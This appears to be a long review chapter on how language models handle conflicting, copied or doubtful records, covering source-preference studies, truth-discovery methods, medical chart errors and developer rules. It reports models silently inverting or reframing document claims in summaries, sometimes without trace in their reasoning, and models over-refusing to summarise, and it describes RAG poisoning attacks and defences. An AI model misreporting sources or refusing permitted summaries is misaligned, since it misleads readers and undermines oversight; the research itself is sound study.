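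Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested how 13 open models choose between conflicting records, and whether repetition changes the choice. They showed each model two tables about an invented person, building or event. The tables differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and both versions were equally plausible. There were 7,440 such pairs.

The sources were invented too, so that no model could know their reputations. They were government agencies, newspapers with typical names such as "Herald", private people with common American names, and social media accounts such as @GrantedMortal7505. The model had to pick answer A or answer B, and the researchers read off the probability it gave to each. Their source preference metric is

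$$SP=P(A\mid C')-P(A\mid C)$$

where *C* is the prompt without sources and *C*′ is the same prompt with a source named for each table. If a model gives A 50% without sources, and 70% when A comes from a government agency and B from a social media account, it prefers the agency by 20 points. The researchers averaged this over all the pairs and showed each pair in both orders.

All 13 models preferred a table with any source to one without. Overall, they preferred governments to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals, whether private people or social media accounts. Eleven of the models preferred both governments and newspapers to both kinds of individual. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. A person's age, sex or academic title made little difference.

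This order is sensible for dates of birth, but no one can calculate how large the preferences should be, because invented sources have no error rates. Most of the models also chose an answer even when they could reply that the question "can't be answered". That reply is correct when the two tables are unsourced and equally plausible.

Schuster and colleagues then tested one government table against social media in three ways. The middle column gives the average change in source preference.

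| Social media side | Change in preference | Side the models then favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two accounts | 33.9 points | Social media |
| One table naming both accounts | 6.2 points | Government |
| The same account's table, shown twice | 30.0 points | Social media |

Under Bayes' rule, the top two rows should have equal effects, because both have two accounts stating the same thing. The bottom row should have no effect, because it only repeats the same table. Instead, naming a second account above a single table hardly mattered, while repeating the table had nearly as much effect as adding a new witness. The models responded much more to how often the text appeared than to how many sources supported it.

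An instruction to assess the sources and ignore simple repetition weakened the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original order. The researchers therefore fine-tuned one of the smallest models, Gemma 3 4B. They kept an unchanged copy as a "teacher" and trained a "student" to give the same answers with a repeated table as the teacher gave without it. The student minimised

$$0.2\,D(\text{teacher}_U\,\|\,\text{student}_U)+0.8\,D(\text{teacher}_U\,\|\,\text{student}_R)$$

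where *U* marks a prompt without repetition, *R* the same prompt with one table repeated, and *D* (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The 0.8 term teaches the student to disregard repetition, and the 0.2 term keeps its other preferences from drifting. A last round of training used only the term for unrepeated prompts.

The training examples used newspapers and private people as sources, while the test used government agencies and social media accounts. Repeating an unsourced table that conflicted with a government table originally had an effect of 45.9 points. The training, together with a prompt to consider credibility, cut this to 9.55 points, a reduction of 79.2%. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government table. When the repeated table came from social media, the effect fell from 33.2 points to 7.2.

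These are large reductions, but they come from one small model that answered without reasoning, and the repeats were exact copies. The method also preserves the teacher's preferences, good or bad. A model that had learned to ignore all agreement, even among independent witnesses, would score just as well on repetition.

### Reworded and labelled copies

In practice, copies usually appear under different names and often in different words. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) searched 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9% were near-copies of an article from another outlet. Most of the near-copies it examined came from news agencies, shared owners or syndication.

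They then gave four models false claims about invented people, backed by reports from invented outlets, and asked whether each claim was true. The table shows how many of 80 false claims each model accepted. The models accepted true claims about invented people at almost the same rates, as expected, because the reports were their only evidence.

| Model | One report | Three copies | Three differently worded reports | Three copies, with a note that they are one story |
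|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

Three copies of one story provide only as much evidence as one report, so the last column should match the first, but it doesn't for any of the models. The note about copying had almost no effect on Llama and phi4. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected every claim, including the true ones, although it accepted most false claims when given one unlabelled report. It seems to have treated the neutral note as a warning that the story was false. All four models are much weaker than today's best models, and nobody has yet published the same test on those.

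When the three identical texts carried the names of Reuters, AP and BBC News, phi4 accepted 55% of the claims instead of 90%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 50% instead of 76%. These drops are reasonable, because rival newsrooms seldom publish the same sentences and identical wording is a fair reason to suspect a forgery.

In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) collected 1,635 disputed yes/no questions with about nine web paragraphs each, and showed models only paragraphs that opposed their first answer. In one condition these were different documents, and in the other they were rewordings of a single document.

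| Model | Changed its answer for different documents | Changed its answer for rewordings of one |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 63.7% | 75.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9% | 69.8% |

Naphade concludes that repetition persuades models more than diversity does. A simpler explanation may be that the reworded sets were larger, since the questions had fewer than five paragraphs on each side on average, while a program can produce any number of rewordings. In Llama, different documents were more persuasive when there were only one or two, but rewordings became more persuasive as the number grew, which fits this explanation. The results still show that rewordings of one document can change most answers. When the prompt already contained a paragraph for each side, extra rewordings had less influence, at least in Llama.

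### Estimating reliability from agreement

Combining sources is easy if a reader knows how reliable each one is, but usually nobody knows this. Truth discovery, a family of methods older than today's language models, estimates the sources' reliability and the true answers together. These methods give more weight to answers from sources they rate as reliable, and they rate a source as more reliable when its answers have more weight. Two recent systems apply this idea to retrieved documents.

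Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, call theirs RA-RAG. They adapted it from a method by Li and Yu for combining the labels that crowdworkers give to data. Before anyone uses the system, it rates the sources:

1. It gives every source *i* the same weight, *v*ᵢ = 1.
2. It puts a set of test questions to the model, using one source's documents at a time. A filter replaces answers that the documents don't support with "I don't know", and another program groups answers that mean the same.
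3. For each question, it picks the answer with the greatest total weight:

$$\hat y=\arg\max_u \sum_i v_i\,\mathbb 1(\hat y_i=u)$$

4. It estimates each source's reliability *w*ᵢ as the share of its answers that match the winning ones, leaving out "I don't know".
5. It sets new weights, *v*ᵢ = *Nw*ᵢ − 1, where *N* is the number of possible answers, and goes back to step 3 until the weights settle.

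A source that only guesses is right with probability 1/*N*, so its weight is zero. To answer a real question, RA-RAG consults sources from most to least reliable, stops when four have given an answer, and takes the same weighted vote.

The weights are a rough version of the log-odds that Bayes' rule requires. In the tetanus example, with two possible answers, the register would get 0.8 and each child 0.2, so the register's answer would be chosen. Four independent relatives would match its weight, whereas under Bayes' rule it takes more than five.

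In the hardest test, Hwang and colleagues made nine artificial sources. Good sources were right 90% of the time and bad ones 10%, and each had documents on 60% of the questions. Llama 3 8B answered the following percentages of questions correctly.

| Method | 1 bad source | 4 bad sources | 7 bad sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 61% | 46% | 29% |
| Unweighted vote | 74% | 63% | 33% |
| RA-RAG | 74% | 70% | 56% |
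| Weighted vote with the true reliabilities | 75% | 70% | 56% |

RA-RAG did as well as if it had known each source's true reliability, even when seven of the nine sources were bad. For each question, the researchers wrote nine wrong answers, and each bad source gave one at random. Bad sources therefore seldom agreed with each other, so even a few good sources formed the largest group with the same answer. The result may not hold when people coordinate to spread a false story, because their sources would all give the same wrong answer.

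The researchers also estimated the reliability of two politicians and a social media account by checking their claims against Google News. For one politician, the estimate was 17.5%, and the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated 16.5% of the same claims true. The close match is impressive, but Google News may have returned the fact-checks themselves. The 16.5% figure also doesn't measure the politician's general accuracy, because fact-checkers choose claims that look doubtful.

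The other system, CrEst, by Adila, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CrEst*, scores documents instead of sources and needs no test questions. It turns each document into an embedding, a long list of numbers that a program computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then imagines a perfectly true document that nobody has seen. Let *d*ᵢ be the expected squared distance from document *i* to this true document, and δᵢⱼ the one between documents *i* and *j*. If documents stray from the truth in unrelated directions, the distances add up:

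$$\delta_{ij}=d_i+d_j$$

Three documents give three such equations, and solving them gives

$$d_i=\tfrac12\left(\delta_{ij}+\delta_{ik}-\delta_{jk}\right)$$

The credibility score is 1/*d*ᵢ. Suppose documents 1 and 2 are at distance 2 from each other and document 3 is at distance 5 from both. Then *d*₁ and *d*₂ are 1 and *d*₃ is 4, so the two similar documents score 1 and document 3 scores 0.25. CrEst repeats this with several embedding models. It then either writes the scores into the prompt as low, medium or high credibility, or uses them to scale the model's attention to each document.

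On four sets of short questions, the version that writes labels raised Mistral 7B's accuracy by 2 to 7 points and Mistral Nemo's by 4 to 11. Gemma 7B gained 20 to 31 points on three sets and lost 4 on the fourth. Much of the gain probably comes from giving less weight to off-topic documents. Embeddings mainly capture a text's topic, so the embedding of a page that gives 5 mg of bisoprolol is very close to that of a page that gives 2.5 mg.

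### When the majority copies

Both systems treat agreement as a sign of truth, so both fail when most of the sources copy one another or coordinate. Suppose RA-RAG rated the register, the son and the daughter on many yes/no questions, and the daughter always repeated her brother. The two children would win every vote. RA-RAG would rate them both at 100% and the register at 58%, which is how often the register agrees with the son. RA-RAG's answers would be right 60% of the time, while the register alone would have been right 90%. Repeating steps 3 to 5 doesn't help, because the same pair wins again.

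If the children were independent, RA-RAG would at least rank the three sources correctly, at 82% for the register and 76% for each child. The children would still outvote the register whenever they agreed, so three sources are too few for this method even without copying.

The failure is more extreme in CrEst. With three documents, the distance between two exact duplicates is zero, which makes *d* zero and the score infinite. Adila and colleagues acknowledge that their method can give unreliable documents high scores when they make up more than half of the collection, but they consider such cases rare. That may be true of an ordinary web search, but in a hospital chart, six notes can repeat one mistake and outnumber the correct notes.

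### Conflicting pages with rated sources

A system can look up people's ratings of how reliable sources are instead of inferring reliability from agreement. *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (Ge, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces CONFACT, a dataset for testing this. It has 611 claims that fact-checkers have settled, each with Google results that include at least one page for the claim and one against. The ratings come mainly from Media Bias/Fact Check.

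The researchers had open models judge whether each claim was true from the five most relevant paragraphs. A majority vote, with one answer per paragraph, was right about 80% of the time. A program that always answered "no" would do about as well, because 486 of the 611 claims are false. Macro-F1 is a better measure here because it averages the F1 scores for "yes" and "no", which penalizes a program that always gives the same answer.

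| Method | Macro-F1, Llama 3.1 | Macro-F1, Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 46.0 | 45.8 |
| All paragraphs in one prompt | 66.1 | 70.8 |
| The same, after removing pages from poorly rated sources | 66.3 | 71.0 |
| The same, after ranking paragraphs by relevance and credibility | 62.8 | 67.8 |
| The same, with a description of each source in the prompt | 68.0 | 73.1 |

Describing the sources to the model improved results by about two points, removing poorly rated sources had no effect, and mixing credibility into the ranking made them worse. Ge and colleagues explain that a credible page may not contain the evidence that settles the claim, and that reducing a description to a single number loses information.

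Filtering by source did much better in AuthorityBench, but its topics favoured that method. CONFACT's pages come from ordinary searches, and Media Bias/Fact Check had flagged only 30% of the misleading sources as unreliable, so even a system that used those ratings perfectly would miss the rest.

### Poisoned document collections

Some false records are planted deliberately. In a poisoning attack, an attacker adds documents to the collection that a RAG system searches, and writes them so that the search step will select them for certain questions. The attacker does not need access to the model. A public website or a wiki that anyone can edit may be enough.

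*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a defence called RobustRAG. An ordinary system puts all the retrieved passages into one prompt, where a single malicious passage can change how the model reads the others. RobustRAG splits the passages into small groups and has the model answer from each group separately. It then extracts keywords from the answers and keeps those that appear in many of the answers. The model writes the final answer from these keywords without seeing the passages again.

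If one passage in ten is malicious, it can corrupt only one group and therefore one answer. For some questions, the researchers could therefore prove that no single malicious passage, whatever its wording, would make the final answer wrong. On a set of questions about current news, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack and had this guarantee for 38%. Ordinary RAG answered 69% correctly, with no guarantee for any. RobustRAG also cut the success rate of two known types of attack from over 90% to about 10%.

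RobustRAG's guarantee requires useful honest passages to outnumber malicious ones. In Hwang and colleagues' test with seven bad sources out of nine, it answered only 20% of the questions correctly, fewer than ordinary RAG. Tests of newer defences also use mild attacks. For example, the default set-up of *PRA-RAG* (2026) poisons one text in eight.

Answering from each group of records separately also has a drawback that doesn't show up in these tests. Sometimes one record corrects another, as when a pharmacist writes "dose of 4 May entered in error". If the model reads the wrong entry and the correction in different groups, it can't connect them, and an answer based on the wrong dose is counted in the vote.

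Another defence, AstuteRAG, has the model first write down information from its own memory and then compare it with the documents, according to *RAGSentinel* (2026). This adds a source that an attacker can't easily reach. But the source isn't always independent, because the model may have learned an old falsehood in training from the same page that the search now returns.

### Grouping copies before counting

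None of these defences checks whether the documents it counts are copies. As a remedy, Metales and colleagues grouped near-identical reports and showed the model only the earliest from each group. In a simulated news stream, this lowered four models' acceptance of copied lies by 10 to 24 percentage points. Their acceptance of true claims also fell, by at most 4.2 points on average.

Counting the groups without a model's judgement worked badly. The program recognised 92% of lightly edited copies, so with ten copies of a lie, the chance of missing at least one was

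$$1-0.92^{10}\approx 57\%$$

Every missed copy looked like a new, independent source. A rule that accepted any claim with two independent sources let through 57% of the copied lies. It also rejected half of the true claims, because only one source had reported them.

This kind of matching misses reworded copies. When three language models each rewrote 200 articles, the program linked none of the rewrites to their originals. The researchers therefore compared facts instead of phrases. They gave each later report a novelty score, which is the share of its names, numbers, dates and quotations that are missing from the earlier report, and treated any report that scored below 0.4 as a copy. This test caught 91% of one model's rewrites and wrongly flagged one of 100 independent reports of the same event. It caught 17% of articles that journalists had based on a shared source, because a journalist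 who rewrites a press release usually adds details.

When both tests were run on 15,084 real articles containing planted lies, phi4 accepted 9% of the lies in exact copies, 14% of those in rewrites, and 34% of those in rewrites that added invented details. Without grouping, it accepted between 57% and 67%.

*Grading the Narrators* (2026) takes a stricter approach, based on the way Islamic scholars grade the chains of people who passed on a saying of the Prophet. The system credits agreement only between chains that have no source in common, and the researchers excluded two volumes of one collection because they shared authors with another. The system gave no credit in any of eight cases built to mislead it, such as two chains that led back to one source. The rule works only if the records show who got what from whom, and most web pages and hospital notes don't.

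If two outlets agree on a lie in advance and write it up separately, neither test has anything to match. In Metales and colleagues' simulation, phi4 accepted 60% of such lies with or without grouping. Exposing these lies takes evidence from outside the text, such as a common owner or funder.

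## When to follow, question or refuse a doubtful record

Weighing the records often leaves a model in doubt. In the methotrexate example, the chart lists "daily" for a patient with rheumatoid arthritis, and there is a 17% chance that she really takes the drug every day. Rereading the chart won't settle the matter, but the nurse still needs a summary. These are the main options:

| Response | What the nurse reads |
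|---|---|
| Report and attribute | "The admission form lists methotrexate daily." |
| Answer and flag the doubt | "The chart lists methotrexate daily. The usual schedule for this disease is weekly, so this may be an error." |
| Give both versions | "The admission form lists methotrexate daily, and the rheumatologist's letter lists it weekly." |
| Ask for a check | "Before I finish this list, please ask the patient how often she takes methotrexate." |
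| Abstain | "I can't tell how often she takes methotrexate." |
| Override | "Methotrexate weekly." |

Attributing an entry to the record is accurate even if the entry is wrong, but a busy nurse may not notice that "daily" is odd. Abstaining withholds the useful fact that somebody wrote "daily". To override an entry safely, a model has to know both that it is wrong and what should replace it. A potassium of 41 mmol/L is certainly wrong, but 4.1 is only the most likely correction.

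A comparison of costs shows when a flag is worth the reader's time. Let *p* be the probability that the entry is right. Suppose that relying on a false entry does harm *A*, that hiding a true one does harm *B*, and that a flag costs the reader *C* and leads to a check that finds the truth. The expected costs are (1−*p*)*A* for copying the entry, *pB* for overriding it and *C* for flagging it, so flagging is cheapest when

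$$\frac{C}{B}<p<1-\frac{C}{A}$$

With invented losses of 100 for either harm and 1 for a check, the expected loss at *p* = 17% is 83 for copying "daily", 17 for silently writing "weekly" and 1 for flagging. Flagging is then the best choice for any *p* between 1% and 99%. If the loss for a check were 20, silently writing "weekly" would be slightly better at *p* = 17%. The argument for flagging therefore depends on checks being easy and on readers not having stopped reading flags after too many false alarms.

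### How the task decides

The harm from following, questioning or refusing a doubtful record depends on what the user wants the record for. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) separate requests to report a source, such as "summarize what this document claims", from requests for advice, such as "should I drink bleach?" They think a model should intervene when someone asks for advice, but should not secretly rewrite a document it was asked to report.

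Translation is the strictest form of reporting. If a Polish discharge letter gives a dose as "daily", the English version needs "daily" too, because the doctor who reads it will treat it as the original. Any doubt should go in a translator's note. A summary gives the writer more freedom to choose what matters, and it should mention that a dose may be lethal.

In a diagnosis, the record is only evidence about the patient. If a doctor asks why a patient's blood count has fallen and the record lists daily methotrexate, the model shouldn't assume that "daily" is a mistake for "weekly". Daily methotrexate can cause blood disorders, so the low count makes it more likely that "daily" is accurate. But an auditor counting dosing errors needs every error reproduced exactly as the clerk typed it.

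### The case for fidelity

A model that departs from a record is relying on its own knowledge, which may be out of date. When a guideline changes after training ends, the newest document in the prompt is the one that contradicts what the model learned. The model's knowledge may also have been wrong from the start, as with GPT-4o's figure of 20 mg for olanzapine. In other cases the user may know more than the model. For example, a specialist who pastes in an unusual regimen may have chosen it on purpose.

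Silent correction also hides what the document contains. If the model writes "weekly", the nurse has no reason to ask about an overdose, and the error stays in the chart for the next reader. A doctor who expects a weekly schedule will also take the summary as confirmation, and will count the same general knowledge twice, because the model's "weekly" came from that knowledge and not from the chart.

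*FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam et al., 2024) tested whether models follow a text that contradicts what they know. For each of about 1,000 school-level multiple-choice science questions, a language model wrote several paragraphs of false evidence for a wrong option, for example that wood is magnetic. The prompt told the tested models to answer "using only the information provided in the context", so the option supported by the false text counted as correct. GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the questions correctly without any text, but followed the false text in only 47.5% of cases. People scored 95% on a sample of the task.

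ClashEval, the study with the olanzapine question, counted adopting a false figure from a document as an error, whereas FaithEval counted following a false document as correct. Both scorings are valid, because ClashEval asked about the world and FaithEval told the model to answer only from the text. Readers therefore need to know what the prompt asked for to judge whether it was good or bad that GPT-4o "resisted false documents".

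FaithEval's two other tasks test abstaining and noticing a conflict. In 2,400 cases, the researchers removed the answer from the text and told the model to reply "unknown" if the text didn't contain it. All 18 models scored lower than on the original texts, by 14 to 68 percentage points. Microsoft's Phi-3-medium fell from 75.8% to 7.4%. In another 1,500 cases, two passages supported different answers and the model had to reply "conflict". On average, OpenAI's GPT-4 models did so in 89% of cases and the Phi-3 models in 6%.

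All these models date from before mid-September 2024, so the scores are out of date. The instruction to look for conflicts also had a drawback that probably remains. On ordinary texts without conflicts, it lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 90% to 85% and GPT-4o's from 85% to 83%.

### Silent correction

FaithEval can show that a model departed from a text, but not whether the reader could have noticed. Zahraei and colleagues studied this in *Emergent Unfaithfulness* with 940 pairs of documents they wrote. The documents average 264 words, and each presents a claim as the conclusion of a large study at several institutions. Both documents in a pair use the same template, but one makes a claim that models agree with and the other makes a conflicting claim. Any difference between the summaries of the two documents must therefore come from the claim.

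The claims fall into ten categories. Four involve safety, such as health misinformation and social bias. Others involve plain facts or mathematics, and the remaining ones, on topics such as politics and unsettled science, serve as controls because models have no firm opinion on them. The researchers tested 22 versions of models from eight families and asked for a one-sentence summary. Another model, Qwen2.5-32B, then sorted the summaries into eight categories. Here they are with invented examples, for a document that reports that a large study confirmed that daily methotrexate is safe in rheumatoid arthritis:

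| Category | Example | Counted as faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | "A large study confirmed that daily methotrexate is safe." | Yes |
| Transparent disclaimer | The same sentence, then a separate note that it contradicts standard advice | Yes |
| Hedging | "A large study claims that daily methotrexate is safe." | No |
| Editorial labelling | "A large study falsely concluded that daily methotrexate is safe." | No |
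| Appended correction | "A large study confirmed that daily methotrexate is safe. However, patients should take it weekly." | No |
| Interpretive reframing | "This fictional study imagines that daily methotrexate is safe." | No |
| Refusal | "I can't summarize this document." | No |
| Silent inversion | "A large study confirmed that daily methotrexate is dangerous." | No |

The main measure, the FaithGap, is the share of faithful summaries for claims that the model agrees with, minus the share for claims that it disagrees with. Every model had a positive gap, from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Larger models had larger gaps than smaller ones in the same family:

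| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 7.2 (8B) | 26.1 (70B) |
| OLMo-3, after preference training | 11.3 (7B) | 24.7 (32B) |
| Tulu-3 | 23.2 (8B) | 31.4 (70B) |

Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had the largest gap. It faithfully summarized about 99% of the documents it agreed with and 66.7% of those it disagreed with. On the control topics, every model was faithful at least 86.6% of the time, so the effect seems to occur only when a model already has a firm answer.

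Asking for reasoning before the summary made the results worse in several of the larger models. Llama 3.1 70B's gap rose to 40.7 points. When asked to reason first, Claude was faithful to only 10.3% of the documents it disagreed with and 42.4% of those it agreed with, often because it treated the document as a parody or a thought experiment. In 65.1% of its reasoning, it argued that the source was untrustworthy and used that to justify not reporting the claim. GPT-4o more often changed the claim without mentioning it in its reasoning, so a person monitoring the reasoning would have seen nothing wrong.

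Calling all of this "silent" is misleading, though. On safety topics, 46.6% of Claude's responses were refusals and 1.3% were silent inversions. A refusal is unhelpful, but readers can tell it isn't a summary. The preference-trained version of Tulu-3 70B silently inverted 46.9% of the claims on the same topics. That is far more dangerous, yet the two models have nearly the same FaithGap.

The hedging category is also too broad. The judge's instructions list "according to the document" and "the passage states" as distancing phrases that weaken a claim. But attribution is a legitimate response to a doubtful record, and a careful human summarizer might well use such a phrase for a surprising claim. Zahraei and colleagues used human annotators only to check the judge's labels, so they did not measure how often people would hedge when summarizing the same documents.

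This affects their most realistic test, which used 328 real social media posts containing health misinformation. When asked for a plain summary, seven models were unfaithful to between 37% and 46% of the posts. But most of these cases were hedging, such as writing that a post "claims" something cures cancer, which is hardly a serious failure. Silent inversion occurred in just 2 of 4,592 responses. The researchers attribute this to informal posts being less forceful than their study-like documents, which leads a model to soften a claim instead of reversing it.

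### Where the habit comes from

The developers of Tulu-3 and OLMo-3 have published versions from successive stages of training, which let Zahraei and colleagues see when the gap appears. It was small after fine-tuning on example answers. The next stage, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains a model to favour the better of two answers. DPO raised the gap from 4.2 to 31.2 points in Tulu-3 70B and from 5.0 to 11.3 in OLMo-3 7B. On safety topics, Tulu-3 70B's silent inversions rose from 6.2% to 46.9%, while its hedging barely changed. DPO probably has this effect because people or models who rate answers for harmlessness mark down a summary that repeats a harmful claim, even when the summary is accurate.

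Safety training explains only part of this. The researchers trained their own 8-billion-parameter models with and without safety data. Leaving out the safety data made the DPO model 7.5 points more faithful on safety topics, but the overall gap only fell from 21.8 to 20.2 because the model became slightly less faithful on facts and mathematics. Most of the gap remains, probably because the model generally tends to rely more on what it learned in training than on the text it is given.

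An instruction to report only what the document states, without adding knowledge or judgement, improved the typical model's faithfulness by 8.8 points but made five of the fifteen models worse. Gemma 3 12B had often reported claims faithfully and added a separate disclaimer. The instruction forbade disclaimers, and the model's faithfulness in one group of safety topics fell by 26.3 points. Training worked better than the instruction. Rebuilding the DPO pairs so that the faithful summary was the preferred answer reduced the gap from 21.6 to 10.7 points.

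Researchers found a direction in Gemma 3 27B's internal activity that distinguished documents the model disagreed with from documents it agreed with. Removing this direction restored a faithful summary in 11 of 12 failed cases. The test was very small, and removing the signal might also stop the model from warning anyone about a doubtful record.

### The case for challenge

A nurse who asks for a summary without knowing that the chart contains an error can't ask the model to look for it. If the model notices the error and doesn't mention it, the patient may be poisoned even though the summary matches the chart.

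People often let doubtful details pass in conversation. If someone asks where to store her mother's daily methotrexate, the natural reply is to suggest a cupboard without questioning the word "daily". Linguists call this accommodation, which means going along with what a speaker takes for granted. Epistemic vigilance is the opposite habit of checking whether a speaker is reliable and a statement plausible. In *Accommodation and Epistemic Vigilance*, Cheng, Hawkins and Jurafsky (2026) use these two ideas to explain why language models fail to challenge harmful beliefs. Their account is pragmatic, meaning that it is based on how people use language in conversation.

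If this account is right, teaching a model more medicine won't be enough, because a model can know the correct schedule and still answer the question about cupboards. That would fit Kawada and Kellis's finding that models give answers they have just rejected in a separate prompt. An easy remedy might be to have the model list the assumptions in a question or document before it answers.

Whether a model acknowledges that a user holds a false belief can depend on how the belief is worded. Earlier research had found that even capable models struggle to do this. *Can LLMs Navigate Beliefs and Facts?* extended this work to nine models and 18 ways of expressing a belief, such as "I think" and "I suppose", and found that the weakness was much smaller or disappeared with some phrasings. A model that writes up what a patient believes about her medicines needs this ability, because the belief belongs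 in the notes even if it is wrong.

*It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) tested 16 models and found that larger and instruction-tuned models tended to go along with the context less than smaller and untuned ones. Zahraei and colleagues found a similar trend with size and count it as a failure, but it is partly good news for someone worried that models go along with context too readily.

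A model can also challenge records too often. Learn2Discern rewards a model for defending correct answers, but a model that defends every answer will also defend the wrong ones. A user who has to argue with a model about each unusual entry will soon stop using it.

### What developers ask for

Anthropic's constitution for Claude deals with both belief and obedience, through the rules described earlier on programming tools, poor websites and instructions inside documents.

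OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. The first version, which Mowshowitz quotes approvingly in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, similarly says that by default a model must assume that quoted text, attached files and tool outputs contain untrusted data, and must treat any instructions in them as information. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by source. OpenAI's own fixed rules come first, followed by OpenAI's messages, the developer's, the user's, and finally guidelines that context can override. Quoted text and tool outputs have no authority unless someone higher in the ranking grants it.

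This ranking determines whether a model should obey a text, not whether it should believe it. A user with authority over the model may be quite wrong about a patient's dose, and the best evidence may be a pharmacy database that has no authority. The same document comes closer to addressing belief in its list of risks, which gives incorrect medication dosages as an example of an execution error. Its remedies include expressing uncertainty and giving users the information they need to decide for themselves.

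OpenAI has since adjusted these rules several times. According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI clarified in October 2025 that a model may sometimes give a relevant tool output implicit authority, if this fits what the user wants and avoids unintended side effects. For example, a coding agent might follow a project's own instructions for running its tests. An update in August 2026 clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

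OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the current version of the Spec, dated October 29, 2026, reorganizes the guidance around five values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), one is honesty, which includes being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, and another is strengthening people's ability to understand and choose for themselves. Silently correcting a doubtful record seems to violate both, since it conceals what the model did and takes a decision away from the reader.

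Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version much like the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that in many of the added examples, several considerations all point to the same answer, so the examples don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. One such case is a chart entry that is probably wrong but might reveal an overdose.

### Whether an open flag satisfies both

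A model has to choose between reporting a record faithfully and questioning it only when it can give just one version. If it can write "the chart lists methotrexate daily, but the usual schedule is weekly", the nurse learns what the chart says and why it may be wrong. Zahraei and colleagues also count a faithful summary with a separate disclaimer as faithful. Flagging a doubt openly is also safer when the model is wrong, for example because its knowledge is out of date. A needless flag wastes a minute of the nurse's time, while a silent override replaces a correct entry with a false one.

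Sometimes a model has no place to flag its doubts about a record. Zahraei and colleagues repeated their test with a task in which models had to label a claim as supported by the document, contradicted by it, or neither. On safety topics, the average gap for the open models was 33.0 points. When they asked for the main conclusion in the document's own words, Claude's gap was 45.4 points, the largest they found. A program that fills in database fields may also have no place to note doubts, but its designer can add a field for them. Without one, the program should enter what the record contains, because people who use the database will assume that it did.

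A flag can also be too weak. A note at the end of a long summary may meet the researchers' definition of faithfulness even if no nurse reads it, so a warning about a lethal dose should appear next to the dose. Some claims are too dangerous to repeat in reply to a request for advice, even with a disclaimer. If someone asks whether to drink bleach, the model should clearly say no, even if a page in the prompt recommends it.

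When an agent acts on records, a warning in its final report comes after the action. If the agent is about to enter "daily" from a doubtful record into a dispensing system, it has to stop and ask someone to check with the patient.

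## False entries in medical charts

Researchers at Mount Sinai, a hospital system in New York, ran the first large test of whether models detect doubtful chart entries. *Mapping the susceptibility of large language models to medical misinformation* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, *The Lancet Digital Health*, 2026) tested 20 models on three kinds of text that contained false medical claims.

| Text | False claims | Accepted by the models |
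|---|---|---|
| Real discharge notes from MIMIC, a database of intensive care patients | One invented recommendation per note, added by two physicians | 46% |
| Reddit posts | 140 health myths, chosen by physicians from more than 760 posts | 9% |
| Short clinical scenarios | 300 cases that physicians wrote or checked | Low |
| All three | | 32% |

Published accounts differ on the size of the study. Mount Sinai's press release, *Can Medical AI Lie?*, gives nine models and more than a million prompts. *Large language models and misinformation*, where the University of Nebraska Medical Center reprints the *Lancet* text, gives 20 models and 3.4 million prompts, as do most other accounts. Either way, the prompts repeat a much smaller set of claims in different wordings. The overall figure of 32% also depends on the mix of texts. If models accepted the scenarios about as rarely as the Reddit posts,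 discharge notes must have made up roughly 60% of the neutral prompts.

These rates come from neutral prompts, which asked whether the text contained anything medically incorrect. A nurse who asks for a summary does not ask the model to look for errors, but even when asked to, the models missed nearly half of the false recommendations in discharge notes.

Every text contained a false claim, so the test doesn't measure how often the models would reject good advice. A model that rejected everything would have scored perfectly. MediPhi, a medical model, accepted 0% of the claims because it refused to answer almost every prompt, as Dennstädt explains in *Medical False Statements*.

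### Persuasive framing

The researchers also presented each claim in ten persuasive styles based on well-known fallacies, such as circular reasoning and appeals to emotion. Only two of the styles raised acceptance overall, according to Science-Based Medicine, a website that reviews medical claims.

| Argument added to the claim | Accepted, all texts |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| A senior clinician endorses it | 35% |
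| Ignoring it could have serious consequences | 34% |
| Many people support it | About 12% |

*Accessing LLM vulnerability to medical misinformation* reports that the effects differed somewhat between texts. In discharge notes, the clinician's endorsement and the warning of consequences both raised acceptance. In Reddit posts, neither made a material difference. In the scenarios, the endorsement raised acceptance and circular reasoning raised it slightly.

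Acceptance was three percentage points higher with the clinician's endorsement, a small difference for what Science-Based Medicine calls a trap. It multiplies the odds of acceptance by about 1.14, which seems reasonable for an endorsement that anyone could have typed. The endorsement may not even be the cause. The neutral prompt asked whether the text contained an error, while the published example with the clinician asked whether the statement was correct. Answering "yes" rejects the statement under the first prompt and accepts it under the second, so a slight tendency to say yes could produce the same difference.

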